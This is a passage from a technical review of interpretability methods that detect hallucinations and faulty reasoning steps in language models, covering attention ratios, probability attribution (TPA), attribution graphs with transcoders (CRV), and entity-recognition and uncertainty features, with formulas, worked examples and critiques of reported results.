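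Researchers usually test these detectors on *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 responses that language models wrote from retrieved material. Human annotators marked the hallucinated words in each response, meaning words that the retrieved material does not support, even if they are true. *LUMINA* (2025) lists the tasks as summarisation, question answering and turning structured data into text. The responses come from six models, including three sizes of Llama 2.

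### Three early detectors

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared the attention each head pays to the prompt with the attention it pays to the words the model has already written. Their lookback ratio for one head at one position is:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})}$$

Here $A(\text{context})$ is the average attention weight on a prompt token, and $A(\text{new})$ is the average weight on a token of the answer so far. Suppose that, just before the date, a head puts 72 per cent of its attention on the 24 tokens of the bridge prompt and 28 per cent on the seven tokens of the answer so far. The averages are 0.03 and 0.04, so the ratio is $0.03/0.07 = 0.43$.

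Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged these ratios over a stretch of text and trained a simple classifier to distinguish hallucinated stretches from good ones, using labels from GPT-4o. A classifier trained on question answering reached an AUROC of 0.85 on summaries when the boundaries of the stretches were known in advance. It reached only 0.66 on fixed windows of eight tokens, which are closer to what a working system would have. Classifiers that used the model's internal vectors scored only 0.56 to 0.58 on the same windows, even though they had scored 0.97 on the task they were trained for.

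As with other scores based on attention weights, the ratio at the date would be the same whether the model wrote "1928" or "1931".

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured the influence of the document and the influence of the model's training separately. For the document, they take the tenth of the source tokens to which a head attends most, average those tokens' final-layer vectors, and compute how similar the result is to the vector at the current position. A high score suggests that the model has kept the information the head looked up. For training, they convert the residual stream into next-token probabilities just before and just after an FFN, and measure how much the FFN changed them. The detector combines the two:

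$$H = \sum_{\text{knowledge FFNs}} \alpha P \;-\; \sum_{\text{copying heads}} \beta E$$

$P$ is the FFN score and $E$ is the document score. Copying heads are attention heads that tend to pass on the tokens they attend to. Knowledge FFNs are the FFNs in later layers whose scores correlate most strongly with hallucination. In Llama2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average document score in good responses than in hallucinated ones.

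Sun and colleagues also tested for causation by adding noise to the copying heads' attention and amplifying the knowledge FFNs. This made good responses less likely, with a larger effect than doing the same to other heads and FFNs. The result shows that these components matter for good responses, but not that they are what goes wrong in bad ones. A second experiment addresses that question more directly. They strengthened the copying heads and weakened the knowledge FFNs while the model was writing, and GPT-4o judged the new responses somewhat more truthful.

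The FFN score measures only how much the probabilities change, so an FFN that boosts "1931" after an attention head has copied it from the document can score as highly as one that produces "1928" from knowledge stored in its weights.

*LRP4RAG* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much the source contributed to the answer. This relevance was lower on average in hallucinated responses, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The best accuracy from a simple cut-off on average relevance was about 60 per cent for Llama-7B and slightly less for Llama-13B. Labelling every Llama-13B response as good would also have given an accuracy of about 60 per cent, since 590 of the 989 were good.

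A classifier trained on the whole pattern of relevance did better, with 69 per cent accuracy on Llama-7B. The best version reached 73 per cent. It takes the 20 per cent of source sentences with the highest relevance, has a language model select the most important sentences, and then has the language model check the two selections against each other and against the answer. Some of that improvement probably comes from having a language model read the text rather than from relevance itself.

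### Dividing a probability among seven sources

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, argued that a contest between the document and the FFNs leaves out too much of the model. Their method, whose full name is Next Token Probability Attribution, divides the probability of each generated token among seven sources. It relies on being able to convert the residual stream into probabilities at any stage, using the same matrix $W_U$ that the model uses at the end to turn a vector into logits:

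$$\Phi(h, y) = \text{softmax}(h W_U)_y$$

This gives the probability that token $y$ would have if the model stopped at vector $h$. A component's contribution is the reading after it minus the reading before it. For a model with only two layers, the readings for "1928" might be:

| Stage | Probability of "1928" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After attention, layer 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
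| After FFN, layer 1 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| After attention, layer 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| After FFN, layer 2 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| After final normalisation | 0.73 | 0.07 |

The contributions always sum to the model's probability, here 0.73, because each intermediate reading is added once and subtracted once. The last row is the effect of LayerNorm, which rescales the vector before the model computes its logits.

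The method then has to divide each attention contribution among the heads. Reading the probability for each head separately doesn't work, because softmax is nonlinear and the results wouldn't sum to the layer's contribution. Lu and colleagues therefore compute how much each head adds to the token's logit, $\Delta z_h$, and use a second softmax to turn these amounts into shares:

$$\Delta P_h = \Delta P_{\text{attention}} \times \frac{e^{\Delta z_h}}{\sum_j e^{\Delta z_j}}$$

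If layer 2 has two heads that add 1.1 and 0 to the logit, their shares are 75 and 25 per cent, so they receive 0.30 and 0.10 of the layer's 0.40. Finally, each head's amount goes to the tokens it attended to, in proportion to its attention weights:

| | Source text | Question | Past tokens | Current token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of head A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Attention of head B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
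| Layer 2 total | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The source text, for example, gets $0.30 \times 0.8 + 0.10 \times 0.2 = 0.26$. The current token is the last one written, here "in", and the past tokens are the earlier words of the answer. If layer 1's 0.10 splits into 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 in the same order, the full decomposition is:

| Source text | Question | Past tokens | Current token | FFNs | LayerNorm | Starting vector | Total |
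|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

### From seven numbers to a warning

A large FFN contribution is more suspicious for a name or a date than for a word such as "the", which a model can supply from its knowledge of grammar. Lu and colleagues therefore label each word with its part of speech and average the seven contributions separately for each of 18 categories, such as nouns, verbs and numerals. This gives $7 \times 18 = 126$ numbers per response. They use these numbers to train XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on responses that people have labelled.

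Averaging by part of speech raised the F1 score on RAGTruth by 2 to 5 percentage points compared with averaging over all words. But it also makes isolated errors harder to detect. If a summary contains 20 numerals, and the source's contribution is 0.30 for each of 19 and zero for the other, the average falls only from 0.30 to 0.285. TPA evaluates the response as a whole, so the reader could not use it to find the doubtful number.

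The table shows the AUROCs that Lu and colleagues report for RAGTruth. NoVo is a rival method that takes a vote among selected attention heads according to the size of their outputs.

| Model | ReDeEP | NoVo | TPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.746 | 0.761 | 0.787 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.824 | 0.851 | 0.868 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.729 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 0.842 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 0.792 | 0.824 |

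TPA has the highest figure for every model except Llama3-8B, where NoVo is slightly ahead. An AUROC of around 0.8 is useful for deciding which responses to check first, but using TPA to block responses would produce many false alarms and misses.

The rows for Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B need some caution. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the Qwen3-8B responses, and its labels matched human ones 82 per cent of the time on a set that people had also labelled. Llama3-8B has no separate training set, so Lu and colleagues chose the classifier's settings using all of the data, then trained and tested it on different parts of the same data. This may slightly inflate TPA's results.

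Lu and colleagues also used a second collection, Dolly, with 100 responses per model, and there the comparison with ReDeEP seems to contain a mistake. The figures they list as ReDeEP's AUROCs are around 0.4 to 0.6, and for two of the three models they are identical to the correlation coefficients in the ReDeEP paper. The AUROCs that Sun and colleagues reported are much higher:

| Model | ReDeEP, from its own paper | TPA |
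|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.795 | 0.713 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.842 | 0.816 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.735 | 0.761 |

On these numbers, ReDeEP is ahead on two of the three models. With only 100 responses each, none of the gaps is very secure.

Extracting TPA's features took about 20 seconds per response on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. A single run over the finished response could in theory supply all the features and avoid most of this time, but it needed more than the card's 40 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers processed one token at a time. LRP4RAG took 14 to 21 seconds per response. For a chatbot with many users, either method would add a lot of computing time.

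### Does an exact sum reveal causes?

TPA's contributions always sum to the right total, but this doesn't show that they are causes. The intermediate terms cancel whatever method is used to convert the intermediate vectors into probabilities, as long as the last probability is the model's real output. ReDeEP normalises each vector before converting it, and TPA doesn't. If TPA did, LayerNorm's contribution would be exactly zero and the other contributions would change, but the total would still be 0.73. We therefore can't use the total to decide which of the two decompositions is right.

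The contribution TPA assigns to a component also depends on when the component acts. Suppose "1928" and "1931" start with equal logits, and two FFNs each add 2 to the logit of "1928". The first raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and the second raises it from 0.88 to 0.98. TPA would assign them contributions of 0.38 and 0.10, although they changed the logit by the same amount. Removing either one, with everything else unchanged, would lower the final probability by 0.10.

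Other influences get no credit. An attention head in an early layer might pick up the word "first" and direct a later head towards one of the dates. If the early head doesn't change the reading for "1928" at the time, its contribution is zero, even though removing it could change the answer. In the worked example, by contrast, head B received a quarter of the layer's contribution despite adding nothing to the logit, because the softmax gives every head a positive share.

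The labels on the seven sources are also less precise than they seem. An FFN may be processing information that an attention head has just fetched from the document, in which case the FFN's contribution doesn't measure reliance on training. Past tokens may also carry information from the document, which is the problem CAGE addresses.

Lu and colleagues' ablations removed features from the classifier, not components from the language model, so they show which features help to predict hallucinations. Testing whether the feature values reflect causes would require removing the source text or switching off a component, then checking whether the probability falls by about as much as TPA attributes to it.

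### When the same signal points both ways

Lu and colleagues applied SHAP to their trained classifiers to see which features most influenced their predictions. For Llama2-7B, one of these was LayerNorm's contribution to numerals. A high value indicated hallucination in that model but an accurate response in Llama2-13B. They suggest that larger models may use LayerNorm differently to regulate their output.

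LayerNorm would be an odd source of false numbers, because it mainly rescales the vector and doesn't bring in information from elsewhere. If it triples the logits, for example, a gap of 1 between "1928" and "1931" becomes a gap of 3, and the probability of "1928" rises from 0.73 to 0.95 without any new information about the date. TPA measures LayerNorm's contribution as the difference between the real probability and one calculated without normalisation, so part of that contribution may come from how the second probability is calculated.

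SHAP also explains the classifier, not Llama. Because TPA's seven contributions are related through their sum, two classifiers may use the same feature differently. The reversal could therefore reflect a difference between the language models, the classifiers, or both.

A rule such as "distrust numbers with a high LayerNorm contribution" would help with one model but mislead with a larger model from the same family. The strongest signal also varied: it was the source's contribution to nouns for Llama 2 and Mistral, but its contribution to prepositions for Llama3-8B. Because of these differences, TPA needs labelled examples from each model.

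### Detectors without faithful features

A detector only needs features that differ between good and bad responses, whether or not those features are faithful. NoVo, which doesn't divide up the probability, came within 0.03 of TPA on all three Llama models.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, goes further and disclaims any causal reading. The method measures how far each head's attention is from being evenly spread:

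$$D = \log T - H(P)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and $H(P)$ is the entropy of its attention weights, computed with natural logarithms. With four tokens, $D$ is 0 if the attention is even and 1.39 if it all falls on one token. A classifier then combines the averages for all the heads.

The labels here indicate whether an answer is correct, not whether a source supports it. For three small models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 0.77 to 0.95 on arithmetic word problems. Wrong answers more often came with extremely concentrated attention, although one might expect a model that doesn't know the answer to spread its attention widely. Errors evidently accompany other patterns besides low attention to the relevant text.

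van Dijk checked whether the classifier was picking up something trivial, and found that the length of the prompt, the length of the answer and the number of digits in it were all close to useless as predictors. TPA could use a similar check. It fills in zeros when a response has no numerals, so its features also reveal what kind of text the model wrote. If one of RAGTruth's tasks produces more hallucinations than the others, a classifier could gain simply by recognising the task.

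Attention to the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, gave an AUROC of 0.77 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.87 for attention during the answer. Van Dijk takes this as a sign that ambiguous prompts cause some of the errors. The result could equally mean that difficult questions produce recognisable attention patterns.

Removing the 50 heads that most influenced the classifier raised its AUROC slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, presumably because many other heads carry much the same signal. The heads that a detector relies on most are therefore poor evidence of where errors arise.

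Features with no known causal role can't be used to explain to a user why a response is suspect, and there is less reason to expect them to keep working in new conditions. In a comparison that van Dijk took from another paper, ReDeEP scored 0.49 on HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, no better than guessing. The comparison may be partly unfair, since ReDeEP identified copying heads only for Llama models.

### Moving to a new model

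Detectors trained on older models often fail on a new one, which makes it hard to avoid the work of labelling the new model's responses. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) show why in *LEMON*. They computed lookback ratios for the same hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The correlation between heads in matching positions was 0.04. One head's ratio was close to the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral.

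The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the heads and rearranging the layer's weights to match does not change what the model computes. So if a detector relies on head 13 in layer 30 of one model, there is no reason to expect the head at that position in another model to behave similarly.

Chuang and colleagues moved Lookback Lens from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B with some success, but only after fitting a regression that mapped the larger model's 1,600 heads to the smaller one's 1,024. The transferred detector had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 on stretches of text with known boundaries, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained on the larger model.

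LEMON (which has nothing to do with the record-matching tool of the same name) avoids the translation. It treats the tokens as a network linked by attention weights, and processes this network in a way that doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered. It also uses the probability of each token. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five models, tested it on a sixth that it had never seen, and repeated this for each of the six. The mean AUROCs for single tokens on RAGTruth were:

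| Detector | Mean AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.694 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON without the attention network | 0.645 |
| Token probability | 0.598 |
| Lookback Lens, after matching up the heads | 0.571 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |

These scores are for tokens and TPA's are for whole responses, so the two aren't comparable. LEMON clearly transfers better than its rivals, but with an AUROC of 0.694 it still makes many errors. The attention network and the token probabilities each achieve most of LEMON's performance on their own, so its advantage doesn't come entirely from attention. LEMON adds only about 6 to 8 per cent to the time Llama-2-13B takes to write a response.

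LEMON did about as well on ten other models that answered general questions without a source document, with a mean AUROC of 0.677 against 0.538 for token probability. It can't have been detecting neglect of the source there, so some of what these detectors pick up must be a more general sign of error.

None of these studies ran a detector on a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and their results differ on the effect of size. Hu, He and colleagues found hallucinations harder to detect in Llama-13B than in Llama-7B, at least when they used a relevance cut-off, whereas ReDeEP and TPA both did better on the larger model. All the methods need white-box access.

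### Bringing the text back in

Better measurements of how much an answer draws on its source wouldn't solve the problem of the misread building sentence. Someone, or something, has to look at what the sentence says. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, use attribution to choose the passages and a small language model to read them:

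1. Split the source and the response into fragments, such as sentences.
2. Use AttnLRP to score how much each earlier token contributed to each token of the response.
3. Combine these scores into one score for every pair of fragments, using only words that carry meaning, such as nouns, verbs, names and negations.
4. Link each response fragment to the fragments that contributed most to it. The links form a graph.
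5. Give each response fragment, together with the text of the fragments linked to it, to AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether one text agrees with another.
6. Flag the response if the share of suspect fragments exceeds a chosen limit.

On the bridge question, step 4 should link the answer to the building sentence. AlignScore could then detect that the sentence is about building work.

The method's F1 scores on RAGTruth were 76.6 for Llama-7B and 81.8 for Llama-13B, compared with 73.5 and 75.9 for LRP4RAG. These scores treat good responses as the positive class, which inflates them. Labeling every response good would score about 65 and 75 on the same data.

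Hu, Li and colleagues also tested whether their graph is faithful, and it beat a random ranking on deletion and insertion tests. A random ranking is a weak baseline, but these tests concern the language model itself, unlike TPA's ablations.

It remains unclear how much the graph adds to the detector. AlignScore worked best with 15 linked fragments, and a short document may not have many more than that. The main comparisons don't test the same classifier with fragments chosen by a method that needs less compute, such as similarity to the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' check with ContextCite also lacked this comparison.

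The classifier also judges each response fragment using only the fragments linked directly to it. If the model wrongly writes "The bridge opened in 1928" and then adds "It was therefore three years old in 1931", the second sentence may pass the check because it agrees with the first. Hu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores errors that spread through the graph in this way.

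## Can attribution graphs expose a faulty reasoning step?

When a model makes an arithmetic mistake, there may be no document to check the answer against. Suppose a model is working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly writes that 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplies 14 by 7, although the brackets require it to add 7 first. The text doesn't show what led to the mistake. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in attribution graphs, whose nodes are features inside the model. They trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from the graphs alone.

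### Transcoders

FFNs are hard to read because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations. A transcoder is a substitute that researchers train to give the same output as an FFN from the same input. It has many more units than the FFN, but only a few are active at once. If $x$ is the vector going in, then:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

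The function $\sigma$ sets all but the strongest entries of $f$ to zero. Each entry is a feature, as in a sparse autoencoder, and people interpret it by reading the texts on which it is most active. Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder with 131,072 features for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each transcoder kept the 128 strongest features for each token, about one in a thousand.

A transcoder reproduces the FFN's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the vector it receives. Researchers can therefore replace the FFN with a transcoder and trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

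### From features to a graph

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one position in the text. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the likeliest next tokens and "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activity multiplied by a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a "multiplication" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on the logit for "Multiply", so it contributes 2. If a feature for nested brackets contributes −0.6 and an error node contributes 0.1, the total is 1.5. The contributions add up exactly because the method fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for this prompt, so everything between one feature and the next is linear.

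A feature can also act through other features, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) adds up the influence along all paths, using the same series that CAGE uses for sentences, then deletes the least influential nodes. This typically removes 90 per cent of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains.

In their graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one set of features computes the last digit of 5 from the 6 and the 9, another estimates that the sum is near 92, and together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

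### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Reading such graphs by hand is slow. Zhao and colleagues' method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), reduces each one to a list of numbers:

1. Replace every FFN in the model with its transcoder.
2. At the end of each reasoning step, trace influence back from the likeliest next tokens to the features and input tokens. (The code comes from a free library, the subject of Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).)
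3. Keep the nodes and edges that carry about 80 per cent of the influence, and summarise them. The summary includes the number of active features in each layer, their average and maximum activity, how densely they connect, the length of the shortest path from an input token to the output, and the entropy of the next-token probabilities.
4. Give these numbers to a classifier made of many small decision trees, which predicts whether the step is wrong.

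The problems were Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For the first two sets, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a program each labeled every step as correct or incorrect, and the researchers kept only the steps where the two labels matched. A program can't easily check word problems, so the GSM8K labels came from the larger model alone, with some manual review. The researchers discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation on a wrong number counts as correct.

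| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, best rival method | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| AUROC, CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Average precision, CRV | 1.0% | 28.9% | 14.3% |
| Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors | 79% | 37% | 80% |

CRV had the highest AUROC on all three sets. The best competing methods used only the logits and needed no labelled examples, so part of CRV's lead may come from training on such examples. Zhao and colleagues did train probes on the model's internal vectors, averaged over each step, but these never scored above 0.56.

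Precision, the share of flagged steps that are really wrong, is tiny on Boolean problems because errors are so rare. Out of 100,000 steps, about 200 are wrong. To catch 190 of them, CRV also has to flag some 79,000 correct steps, so only about one flag in 400 is right. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it compares wrong and correct steps in pairs, however rare the wrong ones are. The Boolean AUROC is also less certain than the size of the dataset suggests, since the test set, a fifth of the data, contains only about 50 wrong steps.

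CRV is more useful for identifying correct arithmetic steps than for finding wrong ones. At the same setting, it passes 63 per cent of the correct steps, and only about one in 1,000 of the steps it passes is wrong, compared with 12 in 1,000 overall. But a calculator could check these steps without error, so a detector is more valuable on word problems, where CRV is weaker.

### What did the classifier learn?

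Zhao and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that faulty computations leave a distinctive structure in the graph. Some of their tests suggest a less specific explanation. When they removed the measures of the graph's shape, such as its density, the AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 0.925 to 0.909. It fell more, to 0.883, when they instead removed the measures of how active and influential the features were.

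They also tried building the graph before the model had written the step. This was clearly worse on the two synthetic sets, but on GSM8K the AUROC was 0.703, as good as with the graph from the end of the step. The earlier graph can't show the model carrying out the step. It may contain the plan for a bad step, or only signs that the problem is hard. The later graph explains the token after the step, so it too includes the calculation only to the extent that the calculation affected that token.

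Length may also help CRV predict errors. The total number of active features differs between correct and wrong steps on GSM8K, but this total should largely reflect the amount of text, because the transcoders keep up to 128 features per token in every layer. Wrong steps may well come later on average, since each is the last step the researchers kept from its solution. CRV kept its lead when they compared arithmetic problems with the same number of operators, so problem size can't be the whole explanation. A step's position could still matter, and testing whether length alone predicts errors, as van Dijk did, would help to settle this.

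The classifier transferred poorly from one kind of problem to another. When trained on arithmetic, CRV had an AUROC of 0.570 on GSM8K, below the best rival's 0.626. When trained on Boolean problems, it scored 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of error produce different patterns in the graphs, but a classifier that relied on the length or format of a particular dataset would also transfer poorly. Training on all three sets together brought the AUROC back to 0.905 on arithmetic and 0.706 on GSM8K, but only to 0.652 on Boolean problems. Using CRV on a new kind of problem therefore requires labelled steps of that kind.

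### One repaired step

The example that opened this section comes from Zhao and colleagues' data. The model wrote 7 × 14 = 98, then 98 + 7 = 105, but the correct answer is 147. CRV flagged the multiplication. The measures that contributed most to the flag pointed to an unusually active feature in a late layer, and the graph led to a feature in the last layer that responds to multiplication. The researchers ran the model again up to the mistake and set that feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147.

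In a second case, the model had worked out that 5 + (4 × 9) = 41 and had to make the result negative. It subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. This time the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead.

The first repair provides causal evidence, which none of the AUROCs do, that the model would not have written the wrong step on this problem without that feature's activity. It doesn't explain why the feature was so active. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the next token, so suppressing it may have done little more than stop the model from writing "Multiply", and banning the word might have had the same result. Zhao and colleagues also chose the feature knowing what the right step was. They call the repair a proof of concept. To show that CRV can guide repairs in general, they would have to report how many flagged steps such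 changes fix, how many correct steps the same changes spoil, and how often suppressing some other active feature works just as well.

### A graph of a different model

The graph describes a model with transcoders in it, and that model is only an approximation of the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured the gap on an 18-layer model. With their largest set of transcoders, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. (They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so the match on ordinary text could be better.)

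Those were cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the FFN outputs of all later layers. CRV uses simpler per-layer transcoders, which did worse. On one example prompt, 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 37 per cent with per-layer ones. The rest came from error nodes, which can't be traced back any further.

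Adding the error nodes makes the replacement model's output identical to the original's on the given prompt. Like the exact totals in TPA, this match is guaranteed by construction and doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. A better test is to suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the graph predicts the effects. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on other features was 0.72. In a related test, the two models responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers.

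These tests held the attention weights fixed, as the graphs do. A graph can therefore show that information moved from one token to another, but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits how the model identifies 1945 as correct. A graph of the arithmetic problem could likewise omit the role of the brackets if attention determines which number the model uses next.

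Several research groups jointly reviewed attempts to reproduce this work on small open models. In the review, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, they report that the graphs were generally sensible, but that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace anything important. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

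A detector can use an attribution graph to flag faulty reasoning steps even if the graph's features aren't faithful to the model. A large contribution from error nodes might even be a warning sign. The fact that the graph only approximates the model matters much more to someone who wants to know why a step went wrong.

### Code, cheaper graphs and longer reasoning

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to single lines of Python, Java and C++ written by the small model Gemma-2-2B-it. It reports that graph measures predicted errors better than rival methods in all three languages, and that changing individual features repaired some of the faulty code. The study shares an author with the original, so it isn't an independent replication. Its labels came from GPT-4o rather than from running the code, so the classifier may partly have learned to predict what GPT-4o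 labels as an error.

The computing power required is the main obstacle to wider use. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 32 H200 graphics cards and describe CRV as a scientific instrument rather than a practical checker. Small models need less computing power. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used about 10,400 graphs of Gemma-2-2B, all built on a single A100. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does without transcoders. It treats the attention weights as a graph and describes numerically how each link relates to the links around it. Adding these numbers to four existing error detectors raised the average performance of all four. Once computed, the numbers added less than 0.1 milliseconds to the scoring of a step, although extracting the attention graph takes longer. However, such a graph can't provide a named feature to suppress.

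CRV has not been tried on reasoning models, which search, backtrack and correct themselves at length. Zhao and colleagues avoided them because this activity makes a single step harder to isolate. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduce the work on long reasoning by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence. They discard the tokens the model was most certain of, measure how much replacing each remaining token changes the rest of the sentence and the model's later predictions, and keep the tokens with the largest effects.

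One method is designed to detect unfaithful reasoning rather than wrong steps. It builds one graph of the reasoning from traced features and another from the model's internal vectors for each sentence. A large difference between the two is taken as a sign that the written reasoning doesn't match the computation. The method reportedly outperforms earlier detectors on four datasets. However, the labels in those datasets are based on visible signs of unfaithfulness, so agreement with them is only indirect evidence about the computation. Both graphs are also built from the model's internals, so a difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that the text is misleading.

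*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs that trace only the differences between a reasoning model and the model it was trained from. This could make the graphs simpler, but they might not show an error that both models would make for the same reason.

### How a model decides whether it knows a name

Attribution graphs have also helped explain why models answer questions when they don't know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't know the name and replied that it couldn't find a record of him. They used the graph to trace this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the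 model answered "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, once chess. Weakening the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be very strong to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

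Other work supports the general idea. *Do I Know This Entity?* used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's internal vectors that indicate whether it recognises a name. Pushing the vectors along these directions could make the model refuse questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that adding Jordan's features to the Batkin prompt raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent and made it the top prediction. This result is weaker support, because features specific to Jordan would probably promote "basketball" whether or not they also switch off a refusal.

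The mechanism can go wrong when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Similarly, a model that had often met the name of the Arlen Bridge might give a date for its first train without having learned the date. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test how often weakly active recognition features accompany a wrong answer, and anyone using these features as a warning would need to know that.

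## Can explanation tools show where uncertainty comes from?

When a model gives "1928" a probability of 0.73 and "1931" a probability of 0.27, a user may want to know why the probability is split. Most attribution methods can address this because they only require a number to divide up, which can be the entropy of the answer instead of the logit of "1928".

The scores can then look very different. This table repeats the probabilities from the ContextCite example and adds the entropy, assuming that the two dates are the only possible answers:

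| Sentences present | Probability of "1928" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Building only | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Trains only | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.27 | 0.84 |

For the answer "1928", the building sentence had a positive score and the trains sentence a negative one. For the entropy, leave-one-out gives both sentences the same positive score, about 0.55 bits. Either sentence alone would make the model nearly certain of a date, and the model is uncertain because the two sentences point to different dates. Deleting the trains sentence would remove most of the uncertainty, but it would leave the model 95 per cent confident in the wrong date.

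### Sharing out the ambiguity of a question

Sometimes the uncertainty comes from the wording of the question. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) presents ShaQ, a method that estimates how much each ambiguous phrase contributes to that uncertainty. In one example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank" and the user asks whether he went to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a riverbank.

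ShaQ keeps the model fixed and varies the clarification $C$ added to the question $x$:

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big]$$

The mutual information here measures how much the answers differ between readings of the question, so it represents input-induced uncertainty. In the standard split described earlier, it represents model uncertainty because the model is varied instead of the reading. The last term is the entropy that remains after clarification, which includes uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge.

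The method has five steps:

1. A language model picks out the ambiguous phrases.
2. A language model writes three possible readings of each phrase.
3. For every combination of readings, a language model answers the question five times.
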